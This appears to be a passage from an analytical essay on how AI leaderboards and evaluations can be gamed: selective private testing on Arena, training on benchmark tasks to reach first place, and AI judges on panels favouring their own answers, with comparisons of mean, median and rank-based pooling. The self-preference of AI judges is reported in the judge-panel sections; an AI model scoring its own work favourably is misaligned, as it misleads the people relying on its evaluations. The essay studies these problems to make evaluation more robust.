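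A strategy-proof rule doesn't protect against someone who casts many votes. Under a random dictatorship, someone who casts 10% of the ballots decides the winner 10% of the time. Under median scoring, a person with fewer than half the ballots can't push the score outside the range of the honest ratings, but can still move it within that range. The main defence is to check that the votes come from different people.

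Companies can influence which models appear on a leaderboard without any dishonest votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million Arena comparisons and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. In the three months leading up to the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on Arena and Google had 10.

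A rating based on a limited number of votes contains random error, and the version with the highest rating has probably been lucky. Publishing only that rating therefore overstates the model's quality. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect and also submitted models of their own to Arena. The table compares their figures with an estimate in Arena's reply, and converts each difference into the chance of beating a model rated that much lower (author's calculation):

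| | Difference in rating | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with 10 private versions | about 100 | 64% |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 38 | 55% |
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 17 | 52% |
| Arena's estimate for 50 private versions and 3,000 votes | about 11 | 52% |

Small differences in score can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. Four other models ranked between the two identical copies, and nine ranked between the two versions of the larger model.

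Arena objected that the 100 points came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. The objection is fair, and the preprint is inconsistent about the gain, which it elsewhere puts at about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena also noted that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap. They do, but a company that publishes the highest of several ratings exploits this random error. With the margin of about 21 points that Singh and colleagues report for one copy, the highest-rated of ten identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average, and the highest-rated of 27 about 22 points (author's calculation). If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is genuine, because the company has found a better model.

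Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Arena was defending its own product, and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to Arena and built the Aya models. The researchers disclose this.

Singh and colleagues also object to unequal access to data. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure gains on Arena itself.

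The researchers recommended that Arena publish every result, limit the number of private versions, and list the models it retires. They had counted 205 models that Arena had quietly stopped showing, compared with 47 on its official list. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, Arena promises a public list of retired models. It also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after release, which reduces the effect of lucky early votes. But it still lets companies test several versions and withdraw them, with no fixed limit on the number.

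### Training on the test

A developer can also raise a model's position by including a benchmark's tasks in its training data. This changes the scores themselves, so it resembles bribing voters more than casting a false ballot. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include to bring a given model to first place. The table shows the result for the median model:

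| | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A rough calculation shows why win rates resist this so well (author's calculation). A model in the middle of the field beats about half its rivals, while the leader may beat 95%. Taking first place on a task raises the middle model's win rate on that task by about 50 percentage points, so it would need first place on roughly nine tasks in ten to close the 45-point gap with the leader.

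Models that are already strong are a greater concern, and for them ranks have a smaller advantage over mean scores. On BIG-Bench Hard, a developer could bring 0.98% of the models to first place with five tasks or fewer under mean scores, compared with 0.49% under win rates and 0.33% under pairwise majority. On MMLU, the figures are 14% for mean scores and 5% for win rates, but these represent only three models and one model out of 22.

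The calculation also assumes that a model scores perfectly on every task in its training data. This assumption is particularly unfavourable to the mean, because a perfect score raises a model's mean more than a narrow first place would, but both give the same win rate.

HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford, first used mean win rates because its tasks used different measures. Gordienko and colleagues report that its 2025 edition switched to mean scores because win rates depend on which models are included and are very sensitive to small differences in score. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025) still combines different measures, using accuracy for some tasks and a separate quality score for dialogue. The switch also made the ranking easier to game by training on a few tasks.

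### Panels of AI judges

AI models that judge responses may favour their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found this bias in every judge it tested on medical questions, but its apparent size depended on whether it was measured with scores or ranks. The judge Opus rated its own answers only 0.02 points too high on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them above 99.4% of competing answers. Opus probably deserved most of this high ranking, because the other judges also ranked it first. Some weaker models almost never chose their own answers as winners, so counting wins alone would have made them look unbiased.

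Judges may use the scale differently, so the paper mainly compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the ranks other judges give that answer. By this measure, two GPT models were the most biased judges, although their answers ranked only second and fourth.

One precaution is to exclude judges that share a developer with the model they assess. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies judges' preference for models of their own family and warns that a simple comparison can suggest bias when the favoured models actually gave better answers.

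When one judge on a panel is biased, the pooling rule can determine which response wins. Suppose three judges would honestly give response P a 6 and response Q a 7, but one raises P to 10. P then has the higher mean, 7.33 to 7 (author's calculation), but Q still has the higher median, and two of the three judges still rank it first. Ranks can magnify a small bias, however. If a judge considers two responses almost equal, adding 0.02 to one may reverse her ranking but raises that response's mean across three judges by less than 0.01.

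*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, takes the median of three judges' scores. If a judge comes from the same company as the model under test, it drops that judge and averages the other two scores. The paper compares the median with the mean on 168,383 sets of three scores. On the two parts of the benchmark that required the most professional judgment, using the mean would have changed more than half the scores by over 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. When two judges decide that an answer meets a requirement and one disagrees, for example, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. The comparison does not show whether the median is closer to what a lawyer would say.

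*RoPoLL* (2026) proposes using the geometric median to combine judges' scores when each judge scores several qualities. It criticises earlier panels for using the mean without testing what happens when some judges are badly wrong. The geometric median limits the influence of a minority of such judges, but it does not protect against a mistake that most of the panel makes.

Shared mistakes are likely, because AI judges often have the same weaknesses. *CARE* (2026) lists a preference for long or formal answers among the hidden factors that can mislead a whole panel. If every pair of judges has errors with a correlation of 0.4, the mean of eight judges is only about as accurate as the mean of two independent ones (author's calculation). Taking the median or converting scores to ranks doesn't remove an error that all the judges share. *CARE* tries to estimate the shared factors and correct for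 them.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) tests how well judges predict people's opinions of advertising in AI responses. A majority vote of eight AI judges predicted human preferences less well than one small model trained on such preferences. The researchers conclude that more judges don't necessarily provide more independent evidence.
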